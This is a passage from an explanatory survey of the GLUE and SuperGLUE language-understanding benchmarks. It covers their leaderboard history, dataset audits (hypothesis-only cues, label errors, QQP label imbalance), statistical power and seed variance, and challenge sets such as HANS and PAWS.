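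The rules became stricter. A team may still submit up to twice a day, but no more than six times a month, and must cite the datasets it uses. It may not use the unlabelled test data in any way while developing a system, which would exclude the transductive fine-tuning that Vega v1 used for its GLUE score.

BERT-large scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, and 71.5 with extra training on related datasets. The human baseline was 89.8. On the Winograd task, BERT scored 64.3, slightly worse than always giving the same answer. The human annotators got all 100 of their items right. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues expected these gaps to be hard to close.

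Models passed the human baseline in less than two years. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that two systems, DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena, had done so by early January 2021. Microsoft gave DeBERTa's score as 89.9 for a single model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 90.3 for a combination of models. The single model's lead of 0.1 points means little because most of the human scores come from samples of 100 items. Later entries had larger leads. In October 2022, Vega v2, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 91.3, according to its developers' report, *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*. By 2023 the human baseline was eighth on the leaderboard.

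### GLUE since 2022

According to CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, active competition on GLUE ended in 2022. Researchers still fine-tune models on GLUE, but they now report the scores in their own papers, mostly for encoders. An encoder turns text into numbers that a classifier or search engine can use, but it does not write text. People were still downloading the encoders BERT and RoBERTa in very large numbers in early 2025 because they are small and cheap to run.

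Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) present a new encoder, ModernBERT, in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. They acknowledge that many researchers regard GLUE as saturated by the best models, including large language models, but they still consider it a good indicator of how a small encoder will do on common classification tasks. The larger ModernBERT scored 90.4 on GLUE and the smaller one 88.4. Among large encoders, the older DeBERTaV3 still scored highest, at 91.4.

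In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) similarly justify using a six-year-old benchmark by saying that others still use it, so scores can be compared. Their encoder scored 89.0 on GLUE.

These figures are not comparable with the human score of 87.1 or the leaderboard scores because they come from the public validation data and leave out WNLI. For QQP, they generally use accuracy instead of the official mean of accuracy and F1, which raises a strong model's average by about a point. Le Breton and colleagues also tuned their fine-tuning settings on the validation data, which tends to raise scores.

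Even scores within one table may not be comparable. In Le Breton and colleagues' comparison of encoders, BERT-large averages 82.1, while Warner and colleagues give it 85.2. The task scores behind the 82.1 average are the same as the test-set results that Nangia and Bowman list. They include an F1 of 72.1 on QQP, where the other large models have accuracies of about 90. Much of BERT's apparent gap with its successors on QQP therefore comes from comparing F1 with accuracy.

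Researchers also use GLUE to choose between model designs. Le Breton and colleagues started from a model much like the smaller BERT and added one group of changes at a time, pretraining ten models in full and fine-tuning each on GLUE. Replacing BERT's pretraining text with a much larger and more varied collection of web pages raised the average score by 3.6 per cent, the largest gain. Doubling the size of the network raised it by 2.9 per cent. A different way of splitting text into word pieces lowered it by 2.1 per cent, so they dropped that change. They kept two other changes that lowered the score by 0.5 and 0.7 per cent because they expected both to help in longer training, though they lacked the resources to test this.

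The GLUE format has spread to other languages. *skLEP* (2025) presents a Slovak benchmark modeled on GLUE and describes encoders including DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT.

A high GLUE score does not always predict success at other tasks, and DeBERTaV3 is the clearest example. Its large version has the best GLUE average of any encoder in either comparison. Yet when Warner and colleagues trained encoders to find relevant documents for a query, it scored 25.6 on the standard test, against 38.9 for BERT-large and 44.0 for the larger ModernBERT. Le Breton and colleagues found a similar gap on 56 datasets covering search, clustering and other uses. After identical further training, DeBERTaV3 averaged 27.1 and BERT-large averaged 49.1.

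Warner and colleagues suspect that DeBERTaV3's GLUE scores are due to its pretraining method. The model was trained to detect words that another network had swapped in, which seems to help with classification but not with search. Le Breton and colleagues also blame the benchmark. GLUE has only nine datasets, four of them on entailment, and they think the datasets' small size and sometimes ambiguous labels make it easy for a model to overfit GLUE.

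## What audits of the datasets found

Researchers have been checking GLUE's datasets for faults since 2018. Some have looked for surface cues that reveal the label, mistakes in how individual tasks were built, and wrong labels. Others have asked whether the test sets are large enough to tell two good systems apart.

### Labels that a model can guess from the hypothesis

In natural language inference, the label depends on both sentences, so a system that reads only the hypothesis should do little better than chance. "A man is asleep", for example, follows from some premises and contradicts others. Two groups tested this in 2018 by training classifiers on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and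 two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a BiLSTM on ten inference datasets. Both groups used MNLI and SNLI, the older corpus of image captions that GLUE's creators recommend as extra training data.

| Data | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | BiLSTM, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
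| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The BiLSTM figures for MNLI come from the validation data. A program that answered 29 per cent of the pairs correctly and gave the most common label for the rest would match fastText's score on the matched half of MNLI. On SNLI, the equivalent figure is 50 per cent.

The cues come from shortcuts that workers took in both corpora when writing a hypothesis for each label. One SNLI premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", gives a vaguer count and omits the people's sexes. In the neutral one, the woman sells sticks "to help provide for her family", a purpose that the premise neither states nor rules out. In the contradictory one, she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". A classifier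 can learn that vague counts suggest entailment, purposes suggest neutral and negation suggests contradiction.

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly single words were associated with each label. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared in 108, and 88 per cent were contradictions, because most of the photographs behind SNLI show people doing something and sleep contradicts almost any activity. In MNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that "nothing" was one of the words most strongly associated with contradiction, and "because" one of those most strongly associated with neutral. Even the most common of the five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI appears in only 7.6 per cent of the contradictions, so fastText must be combining many weak cues.

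The length of a hypothesis is another cue to its label. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine words or more, while 60 per cent of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have made many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 per cent of SNLI's entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the other pairs. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their one worked example, about two dogs in a field, gives "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

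To find out whether strong models used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an Easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard part containing the rest. They retrained three leading systems of the time on the full training data. The best, DIIN, scored 77.0 on the matched half of MNLI, with 87.6 on the Easy part and 64.1 on the Hard part. The weakest scored 85.3 on the Easy part and 55.8 on the Hard part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

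The gap somewhat overstates how much DIIN relies on the hypothesis alone. fastText also misclassifies pairs with wrong or debatable labels, which are hard for any system. DIIN's score of 64.1 is also far above chance on pairs selected because the hypothesis alone misleads a classifier, so DIIN must have used the premises too.

Models can also succeed without the premise by using knowledge of the world, not just by exploiting annotators' habits. On SPR, a dataset about the properties of people and things in an event, the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues got 86.6 per cent, against 65.4 for always guessing the most common label and 80.6 for the best published system that read both sentences. It correctly accepted that experts are sentient and rejected the same claim about a campaign, but such judgements do not test inference.

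The result also varies with how a dataset was built. The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, by the widest relative margin on SNLI. On DPR, a set of pronoun puzzles converted to sentence pairs in the same way as WNLI, it scored 49.95 per cent, no better than chance. The cues are therefore a problem for MNLI, which supplies more than a third of GLUE's training examples, but there is no evidence of them in puzzles like WNLI's.

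The cues are difficult to remove from a finished dataset. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those. Models can also learn something true from many Easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is the mix of examples, and that the cues don't make any single example wrong.

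Later corpora have the same problem. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a corpus whose writers tried to fool a model. A RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI's roughly 163,000 hypotheses got 51.9 and 54.5 per cent on the two halves of MNLI. One trained on the premises as well got 86.3 and 86.5 per cent. Some cues in the hypotheses thus carry over from one corpus to another, although including the premises adds more than 30 points.

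GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set does not have these cues. Wang and colleagues trained fastText on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI, and it scored 32.7 and 36.4 per cent respectively on the diagnostic set, below the 42 per cent from always answering "entailment".

Researchers now use hypothesis-only models when training other models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes one built on the pretrained model ELECTRA. Product-of-experts training multiplies a hypothesis-only model's probabilities by the main model's, so the main model learns little from examples whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

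### Faults in QNLI, WNLI and QQP

The first release of QNLI could be solved as an easier task than the one its creators intended. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MT-DNN, showed how much easier. They gave the model all the candidate sentences for a question, as later entrants also did, and trained it to rank the right one first. If Rel(Q, A) is the model's relevance score for question Q and sentence A, and A⁺ is the sentence with the answer, the training maximises

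P(A⁺ | Q) = exp(Rel(Q, A⁺)) / Σ exp(Rel(Q, A′))

where the sum runs over all the candidates A′. A classifier needs one cut-off that works for every question. If it gives two candidates 0.6 and 0.7 and its cut-off is 0.5, it accepts both and gets one wrong. A ranking model picks the higher score and gets both right, because it knows that exactly one sentence has the answer.

On the validation data, BERT-base, the smaller BERT, scored 88.4 as a classifier and 94.6 when trained to rank. On the test set MT-DNN scored 98.0 and BERT-large 91.1. MT-DNN led BERT by 1.8 points on the GLUE score, and the QNLI difference alone accounts for almost 0.8 of them. (The 1.6 points that Nangia and Bowman say BERT-large gained on the corrected release would bring 91.1 to exactly 92.7, so the 92.7 in their table probably belongs to that release.)

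The practice continued after the corrected release. *FreeLB* (2019), which presents a training method that adds small disturbances to the input, describes how its developers matched questions to find the sentences that belong together, in both the training and test sets. Such a system uses other test items to answer each one, so its score is not comparable with that of a system that judges each pair separately.

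WNLI's validation set gives misleading scores for models that memorise the training data. Two of the baselines that Wang and colleagues trained jointly on all tasks scored 9.9 per cent on it, or 7 of 71 pairs, so reversing every answer would have scored 90 per cent. Several baselines trained on each task separately scored 56.3 per cent. Developers use the validation set to choose settings, and Wang and colleagues picked the jointly trained run with the best average validation score. A fall from 56.3 to 9.9 per cent on WNLI lowers that average by 5.2 points.

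Developers responded by leaving WNLI out. *BERT* (2018) excluded it from the reported results, and the team's leaderboard entry always gave the most common answer. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) still calls the exclusion standard, citing the misleading validation data. Nangia and Bowman objected that several papers had excused poor results by treating the task as broken. The high scores of people and later systems support their objection. The misleading validation data make WNLI awkward to develop on, but they don't make the test labels wrong. The test set's small size is a better reason for leaving WNLI out.

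In QQP the fault is the change in label balance between the training set, where 37 per cent of the pairs are duplicates, and the test set. Wang and colleagues do not give the test set's balance, but BERT-large's published results are enough to put limits on it. If e is the share of wrong answers, the definition of F1 gives

share of true positives = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

BERT-large scored 89.3 for accuracy and 72.1 for F1 on the test set, which implies that the duplicates it correctly identified make up about 14 per cent of all pairs. Even if all its errors were missed duplicates, at most a quarter of the test pairs would be duplicates.

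This drop in the share of duplicates can lower F1 even if a system's error rates stay the same. A hypothetical classifier that finds 90 per cent of the duplicates and wrongly accepts 9 per cent of the other pairs would have an F1 of 88 when 37 per cent of pairs are duplicates and 80 when 20 per cent are. Its accuracy would be 91 per cent in both cases. A lower F1 on the test set than on the validation set therefore does not by itself show that a model has overfitted.

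QQP's unclear labelling rules hurt the human baseline. One response is to rate duplication on a scale instead of labelling it yes or no. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from annotators' disagreements, with data that include 500 QQP pairs. The same four people rated every pair from −5 to 5 and gave a short explanation for each rating.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

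CoLA has the highest rate of disagreement with official labels of any GLUE task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which mainly studies how to read concepts out of a language model's internal activity, describes a feature inside a model that responded to ungrammatical text. Many of the CoLA sentences on which this feature contradicted the official label did look ungrammatical. The researchers then had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from the official label on 25 per cent. In the original validation by Warstadt and colleagues, the votes of human speakers had differed on 13 per cent.

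The researchers' description of the 25 per cent as mislabelled is too strong. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, no system could expect more than 75 per cent accuracy or, with the errors spread evenly over the two classes, a Matthews correlation above about 40. Vega v1 scored 73.8 on CoLA's test set. Either the three models misjudged many sentences, or the labels follow conventions that fine-tuned models can learn but prompted models haven't learned. For example, a linguist may reject a sentence that most readers would accept. If 13 per cent of the labels were wrong, the same calculation would give a maximum expected correlation of about 69, close to the 71.3 that linguistics students scored. CoLA scores above that level may reflect how well systems reproduce the linguists' particular judgments.

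*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates annotation errors in MNLI, which are labels given for invalid reasons, from human label variation, in which people give different labels for valid reasons. Four annotators relabelled 500 MNLI items and wrote an explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. They then judged whether each pair of label and explanation made sense, for a total of 7,732 judgments. A label is a likely error if nobody can defend it on a second look, and a legitimate reading if several people accept it. Of the automatic methods tested for finding errors, GPT-4 did best but still did worse than people.

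A majority label can miss legitimate readings even when the original annotators all agreed. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 unanimous MNLI items as a quality check. New annotators favoured the original label on all 12, but they also chose other labels and gave sound reasons for them. Twelve items are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the finding suggests that five votes per item, as in MNLI's test set, are not enough to show which labels people would defend.

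Two recent studies build on the 500 re-annotated items. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and check the explanations, which would make the method much cheaper. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement with several sources of error. Two months after the first round, the annotators judged the explanations without knowing who had written them, so the researchers can estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators differ from one another and from their own earlier judgments.

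For SST-2, there are examples of label errors but no error rate. *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search for errors in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a selected part of the data and collected the remaining items whose labels contradicted its predictions. They compared each with the most similar item elsewhere in the data, because when two near-identical texts have opposite labels, at least one label is probably wrong. GPT-4o then checked the suspect items, and the researchers discarded any that it judged wrong or could not decide. They found many near-identical pairs with opposite labels in SST-2 and some wrong labels in the test set of every dataset they examined.

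A language model's disagreement with a label does not prove the label wrong, and neither does a classifier's prediction. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) first measured how often language models disagreed with the labels in datasets outside GLUE, which was up to about 40 per cent of the time, and then had experts re-annotate samples. The experts found label errors in every dataset. The CoLA study did not include expert re-annotation, so its 25 per cent is only a rate of disagreement.

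Even a small share of wrong labels matters when models score close to 100. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) argues that errors in test data do at least as much harm as errors in training data. Vega v1 scored 97.9 on SST-2, so 38 of its 1,821 answers were marked wrong. If 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a model that classified every sentence correctly would still be marked wrong on 18 of them.

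### How much of a score is chance

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which examples were sampled for the test set. If a system's true accuracy is p and the test set has n items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √[p(1 − p) / n]. The measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of p about 95 per cent of the time.

| Test items | GLUE test sets of about this size | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Standard error at 90% accuracy | 95% range around 90% |
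|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | WNLI | 3.3 | 2.5 | 85.1 to 94.9 |
| 1,700 | MRPC, SST-2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 88.6 to 91.4 |
| 9,800 | Each half of MNLI | 0.4 | 0.3 | 89.4 to 90.6 |

Two systems are easier to compare when they are tested on the same items, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If d is the share of the n items that exactly one system gets right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d / n). When d is 5 per cent, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points on 1,700 items and 0.23 on 9,800.

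Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent requires a true lead of about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.5 points on a test set like MRPC's and 0.6 on half of MNLI. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 paper by Card, Henderson and colleagues, examined the power of published comparisons. It found that on several GLUE tasks, most attempts to show an improvement on the best system lack adequate power because the test sets are so small. Low power also exaggerates the improvements that are statistically significant, because a small real gain reaches significance only when chance has enlarged the measured gain.

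If one system loses to another on no WNLI pairs, it must still win on at least six (4.1 points) for a simple sign test to find a difference at the usual 5 per cent level. Vega v1 beat Turing NLR v5 by three pairs on WNLI, which is worth 0.23 points on the GLUE score, more than its overall lead of 0.1.

The random seed adds a second kind of chance. It is the number that determines the starting weights of the new classifier and the order of the training examples during fine-tuning. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues studied its effect in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, also from 2020. They fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four GLUE tasks, CoLA, SST-2, MRPC and RTE, for 2,100 runs in all, and changed only the seeds. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation. On the small datasets, many runs failed partway through training. The best RTE run reached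 about 77 per cent on the validation data, while *RoBERTa* lists 70.4 for the same model. Seven points is more than many published improvements. (Seeds have a still larger effect on HANS, a challenge set for inference.)

Part of the gain from choosing the best of many runs is luck. RTE's validation set has fewer than 280 pairs, so a score of 70 has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the best of hundreds of runs tends to suit those particular pairs. If run scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 points above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 points above. A team with more computing time can thus report a higher validation score for the same method. *RoBERTa* gives the median of five runs on the validation data, while Wang and colleagues chose the best of three runs and then scored it on the test set, which removes the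 luck of the validation set from the published score.

### Whether GLUE measures what its name promises

In the 2021 position paper *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, and George Dahl set four criteria for benchmarks. Good scores should reflect real ability at the task, the labels should be reliable, the test set should be large enough to detect the differences that matter, and the benchmark should discourage systems with harmful social biases. They argue that most current benchmarks fail these criteria, and the audits above support them on the first three. Meeting the third can take a very large test set. Detecting a lead of 0.1 points with 80 per cent power, between two systems that differ on 1 per cent of the items, takes about 78,000 items, 43 times as many as SST-2's test set has.

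Bowman and Dahl also reject the most popular remedy, adversarial test sets made outside the training distribution. They argue that such sets guarantee low scores for current models but hide the abilities that a benchmark should measure. This objection applies more strongly to items selected because some model fails on them, like the Hard part of MNLI, than to ordinary text from another source, such as product reviews for a model trained on film reviews, which nobody chose for its difficulty to a model.

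Raji, Bender and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, with GLUE as one of their main examples. They question its construct validity, meaning whether it measures the concept it names. They argue that a finite set of tasks cannot represent general language understanding, so a high score does not show progress towards a general ability. GLUE is open to this objection because its creators reused existing datasets instead of deriving the tasks from an account of what understanding consists of.

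There is evidence that a benchmark can rank systems usefully without covering all of language. As RoBERTa's developers increased its training data and time, its scores rose together on MNLI, SST-2 and SQuAD, a question-answering test outside GLUE. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, RoBERTa scored 83.2 per cent and BERT-large scored 72.0. Training on the GLUE tasks also helped with new data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eight of them, then on 23 labelled examples from SciTail, an inference dataset made from science questions. It got 81.9 per cent right on SciTail, compared with 51.2 for plain BERT given the same 23 examples.

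This reply works best for tasks that resemble GLUE's. SciTail is an entailment task, like some of GLUE's, but DeBERTaV3 did not do as well at document search as its high GLUE average would suggest.

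## Test sets written to expose shortcuts

A model that has learned a shortcut can score as well on an ordinary test set as one that has learned the task. In MNLI, for example, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from the premise. A model that only looks for shared words and a model that works out who did what to whom will both answer "entailment" on such pairs. A challenge set contains examples written so that the two models give different answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on the normal GLUE data, without the challenge examples, and then test it on the challenge set.

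A low score alone is weak evidence that a model uses a shortcut, since odd sentences might confuse any model. A careful challenge set therefore also includes examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that uses the shortcut should do very well on these and very badly on the others, whereas a model confused by the sentences should do badly on both.

### GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set covers many linguistic phenomena rather than targeting one shortcut. Wang and colleagues began with a list of phenomena, looked for suitable sentences in news, Wikipedia, academic papers and Reddit, and made pairs by editing them as little as possible, so the two sentences in a pair share most of their words. Each sentence serves once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, which gives 1,100 labelled examples. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying"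 does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", but the second sentence entails the first.

Each example has tags in one or more of four categories: word meaning (368 examples), sentence structure (424), logic (364) and knowledge of the world (284). A system labels them with the classifier it trained on MNLI. Of the correct labels, 42 per cent are entailment, 35 per cent neutral and 23 per cent contradiction. Because the classes are unequal, the score is R3, the three-class version of the Matthews correlation. If a system labels s examples and gets c right, and if it uses label k on pₖ examples while tₖ examples really have that label, then

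R3 = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(s² − Σ pₖ²) × (s² − Σ tₖ²)]

where each sum runs over the three labels. For a system that uses the labels in their true proportions, an R3 of 0.28 means an accuracy of about 53 per cent, 0.42 means 62 per cent and 0.80 means 87 per cent. These are the scores of the best system at GLUE's launch, the best in July 2019 and the human experts.

The systems tested at GLUE's launch did best where single words reveal the answer. The top system scored 0.85 on sentences with "all" or "every", but slightly below zero on downward monotonicity and −0.26 on restrictivity, which concerns whether a phrase narrows down what a sentence is about. For example, someone who has finished all the homework due today has not necessarily finished all the homework.

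Ordinarily, a sentence stays true when a detail is dropped, so "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet". The word "no" reverses this, a property called downward monotonicity. "I have no pet squirrels" does not entail "I have no pets", but it does entail "I have no happy pet squirrels". When Wang and colleagues examined the predictions, they found that models with attention (a mechanism that compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other) detected when a word was missing or more general, but treated this as a sign of entailment even after "no". A model that does this is systematically wrong, so it can score below zero.

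Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that systems as of July 2019 had improved on double negation but still did poorly on restrictivity, and did worse than chance on downward monotonicity and on sentences with "or". SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic examples but merged the neutral and contradiction labels, so its scores are ordinary Matthews correlations. BERT-large scored 0.23, or 0.38 when trained on MNLI first, and crowdworkers scored 0.77.

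The scores for single phenomena are rough. Eight of the 17 launch systems, some with very different designs, have exactly the same restrictivity score of −0.15, which suggests that the category contains only a few examples. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing one model's scores across categories. They offer the set for analysing errors and do not expect its scores to reflect general performance, because they picked the examples by hand.

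### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set with thousands of examples for each of three shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" whenever | Example on which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
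| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

The subsequence shortcut is a special case of lexical overlap, and the constituent shortcut is a special case of subsequence.

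McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect models trained on MNLI to learn these shortcuts, because the shortcuts usually give the right label on its training set. They found 2,158 training pairs labelled entailment in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and only 261 such pairs with another label, so the lexical overlap shortcut is right for 89 per cent of these pairs. The other two shortcuts are right for about 95 per cent of the pairs they apply to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negative. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training examples as clear evidence against the lexical overlap shortcut.

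HANS has ten templates for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer on only five of them. One template for the subsequence shortcut pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program filled each template 1,000 times, for 30,000 examples. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence describes something plausible, because otherwise a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern that a template needs. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment", because it is often unclear whether a pair is neutral or a contradiction. A model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as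 "not entailment".

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four models trained on MNLI. DA compares words and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words in order with a BiLSTM. SPINN follows the sentence's parse tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure). The fourth model is BERT-base.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
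|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A program that always answered "entailment" would score 100 per cent in the three entailed columns and 0 in the others, and all four models come close to that. BERT's average over the six HANS columns doesn't show this pattern, because it is 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

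BERT's few successes were uneven. It rejected 39 per cent of the false hypotheses in pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but none in pairs that swapped subject and object, like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In pairs whose first sentence has a clause beginning with "if" or a similar word, BERT was right half the time when the hypothesis repeated that clause, but never when it repeated the main clause.

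To see how hard HANS is for people, McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to crowdworkers and to three linguists who did not know the project. The linguists got 97 per cent right. The crowdworkers got 76 per cent, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 people for missing at least one very easy control question. Nangia and Bowman's workers did much better on MNLI, with 92 per cent. The HANS crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75 per cent) and non-entailed pairs (77 per cent), so they were not using the three shortcuts.

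The failure could come from the model or from the training data. Other researchers had found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use it.

### PAWS

Models trained on QQP have a similar problem. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but ask different things. Such pairs are rare in QQP, where most non-duplicates are related questions in different words. About 1,000 QQP pairs have exactly the same words in both questions, and 80 per cent of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a dataset of pairs with nearly the same words, some of them paraphrases and some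 not.

Zhang and colleagues made many of the sentence pairs by swapping words within a real sentence. A program labelled each word or phrase with its type, such as adjective or location, and then rearranged them, putting each only into a slot of its own type. "Flights from New York to Florida" could thus become "Flights from Florida to New York". The program kept a new sentence only if a language model gave it nearly as high a probability as the original, and about 3 per cent of the candidates passed. People then corrected or rejected the ungrammatical sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed.

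Swapping words mostly produces sentences with different meanings, so for a second part of the dataset, made from Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues also translated sentences into German and back. This tends to change the word order while keeping the meaning.

The next table shows the accuracy of models trained on QQP alone and on QQP plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. The bag-of-words model represents a question by its words and two-word sequences.

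| Model | QQP test | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31 per cent of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31. BERT did hardly better after training on QQP. When the extra pairs were added to its training data, it reached 85.0 and still scored 90.5 on QQP. The QQP scores don't show that the model trained on the extra pairs is much better at telling a bad person becoming good from a good person becoming bad.

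The last column of the table gives in-distribution results, since those models trained on other PAWS pairs made in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tested DIIN, a smaller model without pretraining, on the Wikipedia pairs after training it on the Quora pairs. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect classifier, rose from 46.0 without any PAWS training data to 70.5 with the Quora pairs and 92.9 with Wikipedia pairs. So some of what DIIN learned was about word order in general, and some applied only to the kind of sentence it had trained on.

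Wang and colleagues considered the Wikipedia part of PAWS for SuperGLUE but dropped it because BERT scored 91.9 per cent on it, above the 84 per cent their crowdworkers scored. The task is no longer hard for a model trained on enough pairs of this kind.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The original HANS result for BERT came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained weights and training data and changing only the random seed.

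| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched validation data | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| of these, with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| of these, passive premise | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 3 | 24 | 13 |

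The 100 copies behaved almost identically on MNLI, where any two gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the validation examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526. Their results varied much more on HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". One copy correctly rejected entailment in two thirds of these cases, and another never did. The original finding of 0 per cent accuracy on these examples was therefore partly due to random variation between runs, although even the average copy did far worse than chance.

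A GLUE score is of little use for choosing among such models. The best and worst copies differ by 1.2 points on MNLI, which moves the GLUE score by only 0.13 points. The differences in MNLI score are not much larger than the sampling error of the validation set, which is about 0.4 points, and the copy with the highest MNLI score could be at either end of the HANS range.

The spread also affects comparisons between designs. The standard deviation on the non-entailed overlap examples was 12 points. If two designs both varied this much, the difference between single runs would have a standard error of 17 points, and the difference between five-run averages would have a standard error of 7.6 points. McCoy and colleagues recommend running each design several times and testing every run on out-of-distribution data.

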